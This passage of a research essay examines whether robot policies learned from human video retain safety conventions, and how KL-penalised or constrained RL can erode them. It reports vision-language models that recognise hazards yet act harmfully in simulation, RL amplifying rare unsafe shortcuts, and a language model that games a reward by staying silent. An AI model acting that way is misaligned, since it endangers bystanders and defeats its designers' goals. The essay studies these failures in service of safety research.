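Chen and colleagues still doubt that the model understands the hazards. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs whose safe and hazardous versions look or sound alike, such as handing something to a baby. The robot rarely failed when the hazard was easy to recognise from its appearance or the instruction, as with an outlet or a stove. This suggests it had learned to associate certain words and objects with pulling back. The result for the baby task on the real arm is evidence against this, but there the robot only had to tell a few objects apart.

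The refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenarios as the tests, so the results don't show whether the robot would recognise a new hazard. Researchers could include knives in the refusal examples and then test the robot with scissors or a boiling kettle. They could also ask the robot to take a knife away from a baby, which it would refuse to do if it had learned only to pull back when it encounters a knife and a baby together.

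Neither Chen and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues used human video for this training. Their demonstrations were robot trajectories, many of them scripted, and covered few tasks. A large collection of human video could show a parent moving a knife out of a toddler's reach or turning a pan handle away from the edge of the stove, and a policy might learn something from these precautions. The experiments therefore leave open whether human video can teach safety conventions. But human video probably lacks refusals too, because people filming themselves doing chores seldom receive a dangerous instruction and turn it down.

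### Conventions that people show all the time

The rules that pedestrians follow are a more promising case. *SoGuDiff* (2026) lists several, including keeping a comfortable distance, passing on a consistent side and not walking through the middle of a group. It also cites research that derived passing-side conventions from observations of pedestrians.

These conventions should be much easier to learn than the one about soup. Every time people pass each other on a pavement, they show which side they choose. Passing on the left usually takes no more effort than passing on the right, so effort can't explain a consistent preference. A wheeled robot can also take much the same path as a person.

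*SocialNav* (2025) tested whether a robot navigating a city keeps to pavements and designated walkways or takes shortcuts through areas where it shouldn't go. A version trained by imitation on real navigation data scored 58.0 for social compliance. Adding paths derived from video raised this to 62.9. The share of journeys completed rose more, from 65.0% to 76.7%, so part of the gain in compliance may reflect better navigation. The full model scored 82.5, compared with 36.1 for the earlier system CityWalker, but most of its advantage over the imitation-only version came from changes other than the added video.

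*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the people in videos differently, as pedestrians in a simulator. The method takes first-person walking tours from 29 cities and recovers from each clip a map of the walkable ground and the paths of nearby pedestrians. It then replays both in the simulator while a robot policy learns to reach a destination by reinforcement learning. The policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a real robot. In a separate simulator, it succeeded in 81.2% of attempts, compared with 75.0% for the best earlier method.

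But the policy learned to avoid people from a penalty the researchers wrote, which deducted five points from the reward for a collision, and not from copying the person who filmed the walk. When the researchers first trained it to imitate that person's path, the final results were slightly worse. The videos supplied realistic pedestrians to practise around, but they could not teach the policy about mutual courtesy because the replayed pedestrians never respond to the robot.

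For soup, a developer could similarly use human video to learn how children move around a kitchen, but write the rule about hot liquid by hand. This might work better than hoping a robot will infer the rule, though someone has to think of it first.

### Does the language model already know the norms?

Internet text contains many warnings about knives, babies and hot liquids. Since a VLA starts from a model trained on such text, it may not need to learn these norms from demonstrations. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of knowledge. In the first, Sermanet and colleagues used hospital injury reports and the edited images to ask models whether an instruction was undesirable. The highest agreement with human judgements was 84.3%, from a model given written rules that software had generated from the data.

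*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. Three leading models of the time identified the most likely injury in written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%. They were worse at judging whether an action would reduce, increase or not affect the risk, and even the best model was right only 74% of the time. Accuracy was also lower for videos than for text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. These weaker results are more relevant to robots, which have to judge scenes and actions.

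Chang and colleagues asked twelve newer vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, whether carrying out an instruction in a scene would be risky. They then had the same models control a simulated arm by choosing ready-made motions such as pick and place, with the option to refuse. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when in control | Caused harm when in control |
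|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

Asking a model whether something is risky directs it to look for risks, but telling it to close a microwave does not. In 48.7% of the harmful episodes, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised the average refusal rate from 27.3% to 36.6%.

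In another 16.3% of harmful episodes, the model identified a danger but continued, often trying to work around it. For example, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it with the microwave door. A model can therefore plan to follow the right norm and still break it through poor control of the arm.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar gap for some models but not for others. It tested six models on harmless instructions in eleven dangerous situations, such as being told to put down a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of cases when answering questions about an imagined robot, and in 47% when controlling a simulated arm. The increase came entirely from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the two GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, stayed at or below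 10%.

GPT-6 Astra's much better result here may be due to how the danger was presented. Some of Alt's tasks revealed it in written records or on labels, and the robot could speak to its operator, whereas Chang and colleagues' most difficult scenes showed it only in the picture. In 73% of the unsafe episodes in Alt's tests, the models had flagged the hazard but acted anyway, though this share fell to 55% when they controlled the robot step by step.

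### From judging a scene to moving an arm

The models in these tests could refuse in words, but the VLAs that Chang and colleagues tested output only arm movements. Even if the language model inside a VLA still recognised a dangerous scene, this would help only if it changed the movement.

*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) looked for signs of such recognition in three VLAs. It fed them household videos in which a hazard develops into visible harm and measured how unusual their internal states became. As the harm approached, the parts that process images and language reacted more than the parts that generate actions. Much of the reaction came from movement and changes in appearance, and controlling for these reduced the effect near the moment of harm to about a third of its original size.

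*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) found a clearer gap in a driving VLA that reasons in words before choosing its path. The hazard could be recovered from the model's internal representation, but it affected the planned speed much less than the car's recent motion did. This resembles the failure of the driving policies that relied on the wrong cue, except that this model also represented the right one.

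Chen and colleagues suspect that training a model to produce actions can suppress its knowledge of hazards or fail to connect that knowledge to movement. If so, more text about safety would not help much unless the training also linked that text to the arm's movements.

One alternative is to leave the VLA unchanged and have another model supervise it. Chen and colleagues designed such a supervisor, a vision-language model that stops the arm if it judges the task unsafe, and tested its judgement on safe and hazardous scenes. Given the picture and the instruction, it caught 83% of hazards and wrongly flagged 14% of safe tasks. Given only the instruction, it caught 92% and wrongly flagged 25%. Given only the picture, it caught 24%. It evidently relied heavily on the words, but an instruction such as "put the soup on the table" contains no warning. It also judged throwing away valuables to be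 safe, and each judgement took about three seconds.

Google DeepMind uses a similar arrangement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that instructs a VLA. The model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether such a model blocks unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

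A robot that stops near people would keep the soup away from the child, but it might never serve dinner to a seated family. The person in the kitchen follows a more precise rule that allows the pan to pass near the child but not over them. A supervisor would need to distinguish these two cases and be able to make the VLA take another route.

### Habits that depend on a human body

A robot that faithfully copies a careful person may still be dangerous if its body works differently. Someone who squeezes past a child with a pan can feel the child against an elbow, and the arm gives way. A stiff robot arm might push the child over. A person who picks up a cup and finds it too hot won't hand it to a child. A video may show a few people handing over cups and a few putting them down, but not that the cups they put down were too hot. A robot without a temperature sensor could copy both actions but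 couldn't tell when to do which.

A grasp that is safe for a person can also be unsafe for a robot. Most of the weight of a pan of soup is far from the handle, and a person's wrist and fingers stop the pan from tipping. A simple clamp gripping the same spot might let it rotate. In ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues gave models a similar problem. They told the models that the robot had a simple clamp and asked where it could safely grip an object with an off-centre weight. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers.

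In a more general test, models were given the limits of a robot's body, such as how much it could lift or how much heat it could tolerate, and asked to point to objects in a picture that it could safely handle. The models broke these limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 most often broke limits on the shape and type of gripper. GPT-5 had just as much trouble with what objects were made of.

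These figures show that leading models in 2025 often failed to adjust for the limits of a robot's body, even when told about them. A policy cloned from human video may not be told at all. The figures don't measure how often a human habit becomes dangerous when a robot copies it. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on 200 examples with explicit reasoning about these limits, then used RL to penalise violations. This model broke the limits less often than any other they tested, so developers may be able to teach a robot about its body separately from what it learns by watching people.

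### Careless people on video

People in everyday videos don't always behave safely. They leave knives near the edge of a counter and reach over children when they are in a hurry. Jindal and colleagues cite National Safety Council figures of 62 million injuries and nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. More than half of such deaths typically happen at home.

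Injury figures are a poor guide to how much carelessness a robot would see, because most careless acts hurt nobody. Careless acts also tend to look like successful demonstrations. If a parent passes a pan over a child and puts it safely on the table, a developer who filters the videos by outcome will keep the clip. A more useful measure would be unsafe acts per hour of training video, counted by people who watched how the task was done as well as how it ended.

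Behaviour cloning would reproduce these habits along with the careful ones. If one person in twenty reaches over the child, a policy that matched the recordings perfectly would do so about one time in twenty. The person may have judged that the child was sitting still and that their own grip was secure, and could have pulled back if either changed. A robot that copied only how often people take the shortcut would lack that judgement, and perhaps the reflexes to pull back.

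But careless clips also show unsafe behaviour, which careful demonstrations leave out. If an annotator marked the moment when the pan passed over the child as a mistake, the developer would have a real example of what to avoid. Chen and colleagues had to construct their hazardous scenes. A large collection of human video probably contains many already, though someone would have to find and label them.

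## Why would reinforcement learning keep some copied habits and remove others?

Suppose a robot has learned from people to carry soup around a child rather than over them, and does so on 99% of trips. Its developer then trains it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends partly on speed. Reaching over the child now earns a higher return, which is the total reward for a trip.

To stop RL from changing the copied policy too much, developers often add a KL penalty. KL divergence compares the new probability of each route with the old one:

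KL = sum over routes of new × log(new / old)

It is zero if the two policies match, and it grows when the new policy often does something that the old one rarely did. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training then tries to maximise

average return − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The best policy under the penalty

At the best balance, moving a little probability from one route to another no longer helps. Adding a little probability to a route gains that route's return but changes the penalty by β × (log(new / old) + 1). The difference between the two must therefore be the same for every route. The +1 is the same everywhere, so it can go into the constant:

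return − β × log(new / old) = constant

Solving for the new probability gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(return / β)

The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the relation for whole sequences of actions, as a choice between routes requires. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) states the same relation for robot policies. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the old policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

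In the soup example, the odds of reaching over start at 1 to 99. If reaching over saves time worth 0.1 of return, RL with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds by exp(0.1 / 0.05), or about 7.4, and the robot reaches over on about 7% of trips. With β = 0.02, the multiplier is about 148, and the robot reaches over on 60% of trips. With β = 0.01, it reaches over on more than 99% of trips.

Without a KL penalty, a behaviour with even a tiny advantage eventually replaces the others completely. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) omits the penalty, partly because it might keep a robot from discovering new behaviours. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return itself creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure.

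Some developers swap the old and new policies in the KL formula. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a VLA, and also tries continuing behaviour cloning on the demonstrations during RL, which has the same mathematical form. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy for the swapped penalty. Under its formula, the robot in the soup example reaches over on 51% of trips with β = 0.05 and on 80% with β = 0.02. The swapped penalty is better at preventing a common habit from disappearing altogether, but much worse at preventing a rare shortcut from becoming common.

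### Costly, helpful and neutral habits

With the usual penalty, what happens to the detour depends on how reaching over affects the return.

| Effect of reaching over on the return | Trips on which the robot reaches over, β = 0.05 | Trips on which the robot reaches over, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.1 | 7% | 60% |
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Lowers it by 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.007% |

Many safety conventions take time, and common rewards penalise slowness. Amin and colleagues subtract one point for every step until the robot succeeds, then scale the total by the longest time the task can take. A detour that adds three seconds to a task with a 30-second limit would lower the scaled total by 0.1, as in the first row. A reward for success alone can also favour speed. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, give a reward of 1 for success but discount it the later it comes. With a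 discount of 1% per step, succeeding ten steps later reduces the reward by about a tenth.

Other conventions help with the task, and RL should strengthen those. In Amin and colleagues' espresso task, a robot that spills the coffee has failed. Suppose success with the soup is worth 1, and leaning over the child spills it on 20% of trips. The spills lower the average reward by 0.2, which outweighs the 0.1 saved by skipping the detour, so RL makes the detour more common. But if someone prevents the spills by putting a lid on the pan, leaning over the child earns more reward again, although a dropped pan could still burn the child.

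Some conventions make no difference to the reward. *SimpleVLA-RL* gives every successful attempt a reward of 1, whatever the route, and skips any group of attempts that all succeeded or all failed. If the robot always delivers the soup in time, this training doesn't favour either route.

In theory, RL leaves the proportions of two equally rewarded routes unchanged, but in practice it tends to reduce variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained small sequence models with a pass/fail reward, and from all eight starting models the outputs became almost always valid but nearly all alike. *ExToken* (2026) reports that a VLA's movements also grew more alike during RL. A detour that the robot makes 99% of the time would probably survive this loss of variety, because most of the attempts that earn reward include it. A precaution that people take only half the time could be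 either kept or lost.

A neutral habit can also change because the robot uses the same network weights in every scene. If the robot practises in a kitchen without children, RL adjusts those weights to make it faster there, which may also change how it behaves around children. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, since training normally calculates it only for the scenes in which the robot practises. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) notes that an agent trained without its old data has an incentive to forget whatever the new task doesn't need.

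How much a policy forgets seems related to how far it moves. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence on the new task reliably predicted forgetting elsewhere, and that RL caused less forgetting than supervised training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a more moderate correlation of 0.52 in language models. Neither result shows whether a particular habit will survive. Amin and colleagues limit drift by starting each round of training from the original pretrained policy instead of the latest version.

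### How much can change within a small budget

A developer might instead set a limit on the total KL divergence and assume that a policy within it must behave much like the old one. But suppose the copied policy reaches over the child on only 0.1% of trips. Within a budget of 2 nats, RL can raise that to about 39%:

0.39 × log(0.39 / 0.001) + 0.61 × log(0.61 / 0.999) ≈ 2.0

The divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare a behaviour was, so amplifying even very rare behaviour requires only a fairly small divergence. Making the shortcut certain would take 6.9 nats.

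Averages can make the change look smaller still. Amin and colleagues' robot receives 50 commands per second, so a change of 2 nats over a ten-second trip averages 0.004 nats per command. Averaging over trips has a similar effect. If a child is present on one trip in a hundred, a robot could go from reaching over on 1% of those trips to reaching over on all of them, and the average change across all trips would be only 0.046 nats per trip.

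*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in its actions. This suits the soup example, where the danger is that the pan is above the child, and each arm command may look ordinary. The paper also replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises amplifying rare behaviour more heavily. The jump from 0.1% to 39% counts as 26 times as large as the jump from 1% to 7% under KL, and over 400 times as large under chi-squared. Penalising changes in the situations reached led to better results on the true objective in all of the paper's test environments, including simulated traffic and blood-glucose control.

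Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can work well if extreme errors in the reward are sufficiently rare. If these errors are more common, some policies can earn enormous reward while achieving no more than the original policy. In their tests of learned rewards for language models, extreme errors seemed to be sufficiently rare.

### When the copy is imperfect

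A KL penalty keeps the robot close to a policy that predicts what people do, and those predictions can differ from what people actually do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference can make the penalty unreliable.

Suppose a policy is trained on 98 trips past a child, and the person goes around every time. That is too few trips to show that people never reach over. Laplace's rule, a standard estimate for events that haven't happened yet, gives reaching over a probability of (0 + 1) / (98 + 2), or 1%. This estimate reflects the limited data, and people might never actually do it. But RL with β = 0.02 would still raise that 1% to 60%. The KL divergence from the copied policy would then be about 2 nats. If people never reach over, the divergence from their behavior would be infinite, because KL divergence is infinite when a policy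 does something that the other never does.

With 998 trips, the estimate would fall to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that extra data helps much less in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that might explain people's behaviour, giving shorter programs more weight at the start. In one program, people always go around children. In another, they do so until a child wears a green hat, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. If no child in the videos wears a green hat, both programs fit equally well, and more such video doesn't change their relative weight. Once a child in a green hat appears, RL can make the robot pursue reward with a KL penalty that depends mainly on how much longer the second program is.

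Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. The model played a teacher in a text chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, the model was silent less consistently. A 10-nat budget is enough for a model to always do something it would otherwise do once in about 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that human teachers stay silent even that often. A second language model rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat model's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat model's in 89%.

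This is good evidence that RL can amplify behaviour that an imitator merely failed to rule out. However, it comes from text, and the researchers say it doesn't confirm their whole theory. In particular, they did not show that the behaviour that earns the most reward is usually simple, although reaching straight over a child is a simple thing for a robot to do.

Copied policies can also be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes cases where this makes the penalty for departing from the copied policy so large that it disrupts training.

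Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any well-supported explanation of human behavior. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If people never pass pans over children under one credible explanation, the robot never does either. Computing the method exactly is impractical, and Cohen's team is reluctant to trust approximations where mistakes could be catastrophic.

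In the comments on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one reader objects that the plan fails once you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another thinks that people can judge a wider range of results than methods, and might reward a cure for malaria that involved steps they would never take. This is less of a problem for household tasks, which people already know how to do. But a robot with long arms could usefully reach over an empty chair, and a penalty for departing from human behaviour discourages that as well as reaching over a child.

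A third suggestion is to apply the penalty at several scales. Each command might look normal on its own, while a summary of the trip would show that the robot had carried a hot pan over a child.

### A copied path or a learned reward

The formula contains no term for why the copied policy makes the detour. If the robot has learned only a path, the detour lasts only while it increases return or the penalty preserves it. Even a policy that flexibly avoids people gets no extra protection from the formula if avoiding them lowers return.

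The outcome is different if the robot has learned a reward from people that includes the convention. Suppose this reward subtracts 0.5 for passing a hot pan over someone. Reaching over the person still saves time worth 0.1, so the net change in reward is −0.4. With β = 0.05, the probability of reaching over falls from 1% to about three in a million. Weakening the KL penalty would now make the robot more careful, not more reckless as it did under the earlier reward.

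*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found something similar in language models. A KL penalty improved the results when the model was trained with an ordinary learned reward, but the model did better without the penalty when the reward was deliberately pessimistic and so harder to exploit.

In the discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one commenter would rather capture what we care about more accurately and then optimise that. Another doubts that feedback on complex tasks will ever be good enough, and sees staying close to existing data as an important safeguard. For the soup, I would want both a more accurate reward and a safeguard. A learner that attributed people's detours to short arms would leave the child out of the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that learned rewards often fail outside the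 behaviour seen in training, and a robot with much longer arms will often act outside that behaviour.

A person can also supply the convention during RL. Xu and colleagues have a human supervisor mark each attempt as a success or a failure. If the supervisor failed every trip on which the pan passed over the child, reaching over would save 0.1 in time but lose a reward of 1. If the supervisor noticed only one such trip in ten, the average loss would be 0.1, which would just cancel the time saved. Amin and colleagues also let an expert take over the robot, and training treats every correction as a good action. An operator who steered the pan around the child would therefore teach the robot the detour, even though it takes longer.

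### Setting a limit on harm

Constrained RL measures safety separately from reward. The developer defines a cost and trains the policy to

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the most cost the developer will accept. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies this to VLAs. In the soup example, a trip past the child could have a cost of 1 if the pan goes over the child and 0 otherwise, with d set to 0.001.

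A common method subtracts λ × cost from the return, raising λ while the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it while the robot is below the limit. With β = 0.05, a λ of about 0.22 reduces reaching over to 0.1% of trips. If the time saved were worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, λ would need to be about 0.62. A fixed penalty of 0.22 would then be too small, but constrained training can adjust λ. The developer has to decide how often a violation is acceptable, but doesn't have to guess the penalty that achieves that rate.

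The limit holds only on average. A robot that carried soup past a child three times a day could still pass it over the child about once a year. If the developer averaged over all trips and only one in a hundred involved a child, the same limit would allow the robot to pass soup over the child on 10% of those trips. *ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to improve on averaging by measuring how close each situation is to being unsafe and training on the worst moments instead of the total. *VLSA* (2025) adds explicit constraints while the robot is running, without retraining the policy.

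All of these methods need someone to say what counts as unsafe. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how developers of the SafeVLA system design tests for unsafe states and turn them into costs. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained RL moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. In the soup example, the developer must decide how far the soup must stay from the child, whether a lid makes a difference, and when the soup is cool enough to be safe. The people in the videos may never have put any of this into words.

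People don't always have to write the cost function by hand. *OSIL* (2026) learns it from examples of unwanted behaviour, and in most of its test environments the learned cost function matched the true one. For example, a parent who has never thought about a rule for hot soup could still watch a robot swing a pan of it over a child and mark the clip as unacceptable.

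## What has reinforcement learning done to copied behaviour in experiments?

In one simulated task, a two-armed robot has to move a can next to a pot. *SimpleVLA-RL* (ICLR 2026) started with a VLA that had learned the task from 1,000 robot demonstrations. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it to the pot and put it down. The researchers then trained the policy further by RL, rewarding only success, and the robot began to push the can into place instead. They call this a "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut. The robot also started pushing when it had to place one object beside another.

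| Task | Success after demonstrations | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Move a can next to a pot | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Place one object to the left of another | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Place one object to the right of another | 28.7% | 37.5% |

These scores count pushes and grasps alike, so they don't show how much of the gain came from pushing. But the robot clearly kept the goal, since the can still ended up beside the pot, and it abandoned the method used in every demonstration.

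A successful push earned no more than a successful grasp, but the demonstrated method failed in most attempts, so a method with fewer ways to go wrong would earn more on average, even if it were no faster. The researchers had also encouraged exploration by leaving out the KL penalty, making the robot's actions more random during practice, and letting rare actions become common more quickly. RL still needed something to start from, since on five tasks a policy without any demonstrations scored zero both before and after RL. The first pushes may have been failed grasps that happened to nudge the can in the right direction.

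Few people would mind if a robot pushed a can instead of lifting it. But a person may lift a hot pan across a wooden table, even though sliding it would be easier, to protect the table. A reward based only on the pan's final position gives the robot no reason to keep lifting it.

### Practice on physical robots

Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 learned from tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations and then practised on real robots. Amin and colleagues had it fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. Their reward deducts one point for each step, which encourages speed, and includes a large penalty for failure.

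Practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour for espresso and for the more varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. With T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice raised success above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. A convention that takes extra time is probably most at risk at this stage, because a robot that nearly always succeeds can gain more reward mainly by speeding up.

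The success labels partly reflected how carefully the robot worked. In the espresso task, dropping the filter holder or spilling counted as a failure, and people judged each attempt on several measures of quality. But the researchers combined these into one label, and their main results are success and successful attempts per hour. Neither would show whether the robot had begun to swing hot coffee closer to a bystander.

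Another experiment tested something closer to a convention. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where it often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time, without new demonstrations or corrections. RL can therefore teach a rule about how to leave a shirt if someone includes the rule in the score. A similar amount of practice could presumably remove a habit that lowers the score.

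Amin and colleagues' policy has a setting that pushes it harder towards actions rated as improvements. They warn that high values can make the robot move aggressively.

The reward that Xu and colleagues later used at the same company also favours speed. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's newer general model performs a wide range of dexterous tasks just as well as models fine-tuned for each one.

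### Using human video to correct a robot's failures

Human video can also help a robot during practice. A failed attempt shows what went wrong but not what would have worked. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models trained on human video to help find what would work. One model proposes actions, another predicts how the scene will change, and a third estimates how close the scene is to success. All three were first trained on about a million samples of human video and then adapted to robots. Each task also had 25 teleoperated demonstrations.

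When the robot fails, the system finds a similar moment in a successful attempt and uses it to generate alternative actions. It predicts the result of each and trains the policy on the action that seems to lead closest to success. People reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, but never showed the robot what it should have done.

Two rounds of 20 practice attempts per task raised average success from 40% to 81% on seven real-world tasks with two kinds of robot. On the five tasks with fuller comparisons, the complete system succeeded in 85.3% of trials, compared with 52.0% without human video and 61.3% when an equal amount of robot data replaced the video. Each policy had 15 trials per task.

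This is close to the sequence of most interest here, in which a robot learns from people and then practises for reward on hardware, but Chen and colleagues measured only success. Their reward also favours speed, because the third model learns to assign higher values to scenes that will lead to success sooner.

That model could in principle help to preserve a convention, because it learned from people what progress looks like. But like other progress scores learned from careful people, it may not lower its score when a pan is above a child's head. It already misses some kinds of damage. In 8 of 37 failures examined, the robot had changed the scene so much that it could no longer finish the task. The system still generated corrections for 18% of the frames after the error and trained on them.

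### Why retaining skills is different from retaining conventions

Most of the evidence that RL causes less forgetting than further supervised training comes from language models, but some comes from robots. *RL's Razor* includes one robot experiment, which trained OpenVLA in simulation to pick up a can and then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. When policies were equally good at picking up the can, those trained by RL kept more of their skill with drawers than those given more supervised training.

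The proposed explanation is that RL trains on the policy's own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely, so it tends to find a solution close to the policy's existing behaviour, while training on demonstrations can move the policy much further. To test this, the researchers trained a small image classifier on labels chosen to change its behaviour as little as possible. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL, so the size of the change seems to matter more than whether RL produced it.

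Pushcut found a similar difference in VLAs. Its experiments started with a policy that had seen one demonstration of each task, then trained it further on nine of ten tasks and tested it on the tenth. More supervised training usually made the robot worse at the tenth task, often reducing its success to zero, though it raised success in one test from 57.8% to 74.6%. RL raised success on the tenth task in all nine such tests, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%.

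This matters for robots that customers adapt. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence made its latest models available to outside developers, who can upload data to fine-tune them. If that training is supervised, it may erase more of the robot's earlier learning than RL would.

But none of these experiments tests whether RL preserves conventions. An experimenter can test a skill by asking the robot to open a drawer. A robot that no longer walks around the child may still be able to, so the experimenter would have to leave both routes open and see which it takes.

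RL also affects skill at other tasks differently from the way the robot does the task it is practising. A robot practising with cans earns no extra reward by getting worse at drawers, so any loss there is a side effect. But going around the child takes time in the practised task, so dropping the detour can increase the robot's reward. In the pushcut experiment, the robot got better at moving the can but stopped grasping it, a change that tests on other tasks would not have revealed.

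Which parts of the network RL changes may also matter. Many VLAs generate an action by starting with random noise and cleaning it up in a few steps, and small parts of the network called timestep modules track the current step. The output of these modules doesn't depend on the camera image or the instruction. In simulation experiments for *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) restored different parts of RL-trained policies to their earlier settings.

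| Parts that kept their RL training | Average success in six tests |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8% |
| All | 86.3% |
| Timestep modules only | 80.9% |
| The other main parts only | 66.6% |

Much of the improvement was therefore a general adjustment that didn't depend on the scene, although in one of the six tests the timestep modules preserved little of the improvement. If a robot practised in an empty kitchen, such an adjustment would still be active when a child sat down at the table. The detour might survive, because the parts that process the picture of the child would still affect the movement. If the detour disappeared, an experimenter could restore the old timestep modules and see whether it returned.

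### Keeping behaviour in place

One way to preserve a copied habit is to keep training the policy on demonstrations during RL, as a 2026 method called RL-Co does. In the soup example, the result would depend largely on what the demonstrations contain. Recordings from an empty kitchen could help preserve the way the robot holds the pan, but would do little to make it keep the pan away from a child.

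Another approach is constrained reinforcement learning, which SafeVLA and ShieldVLA apply to robot policies. SafeVLA penalizes the policy for the total harm in an attempt. ShieldVLA trains a network to predict whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. Training uses only the task reward when it can, and only the safety signal when it can't.

ShieldVLA compared both systems with ordinary RL in five simulated settings. The table gives the average safety cost per attempt, where lower is better. The percentages in brackets show how many attempts reached the goal without a safety violation.

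| Setting | Ordinary RL | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 45.7 (8%) | 2.66 (22%) | 1.30 (32%) |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 22.2 (30%) | 14.6 (34%) | 6.90 (54%) |
| Household robot, navigation | 13.2 (45%) | 1.82 (59%) | 1.44 (68%) |
| Household robot, fetching | 14.1 (15%) | 8.98 (34%) | 5.50 (49%) |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 45.0 (10%) | 13.4 (34%) | 3.50 (45%) |

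ShieldVLA reportedly reduced safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. The figures in the table give a reduction of about 48% if each setting counts equally, or 55% if the costs are added. Either is a substantial improvement, but the best system still failed to reach the goal safely in about half of the attempts at fetching and reaching.

The lower costs don't show that either method preserved a convention learned from people. The table has no results for the policies before RL, so we can't tell whether ordinary RL made them less careful or they had never been careful. The household robot's policy came from SPOC, which learned by imitating shortest paths in simulation, and those paths are unlikely to include many detours made out of courtesy.

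ShieldVLA's developers set its safety rules. A vision-language model rated each picture on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room the robot had to manoeuvre, and the developers weighted the questions by hand. These detailed ratings generally helped the robots reach their goals. When the developers replaced them with a simple collision signal, the small wheeled robot's safety cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but the share of attempts in which it reached its goal safely also fell, from 54% to 31%.

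That result suggests that a robot can look safer by doing less. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found stronger signs of this in simulated driving. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description, with descriptions such as a car about to crash into a barrier. In the hardest traffic, adding CLIP's scores to constrained RL reduced the share of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%. An episode counted as catastrophic if its total cost was more than four times the limit.

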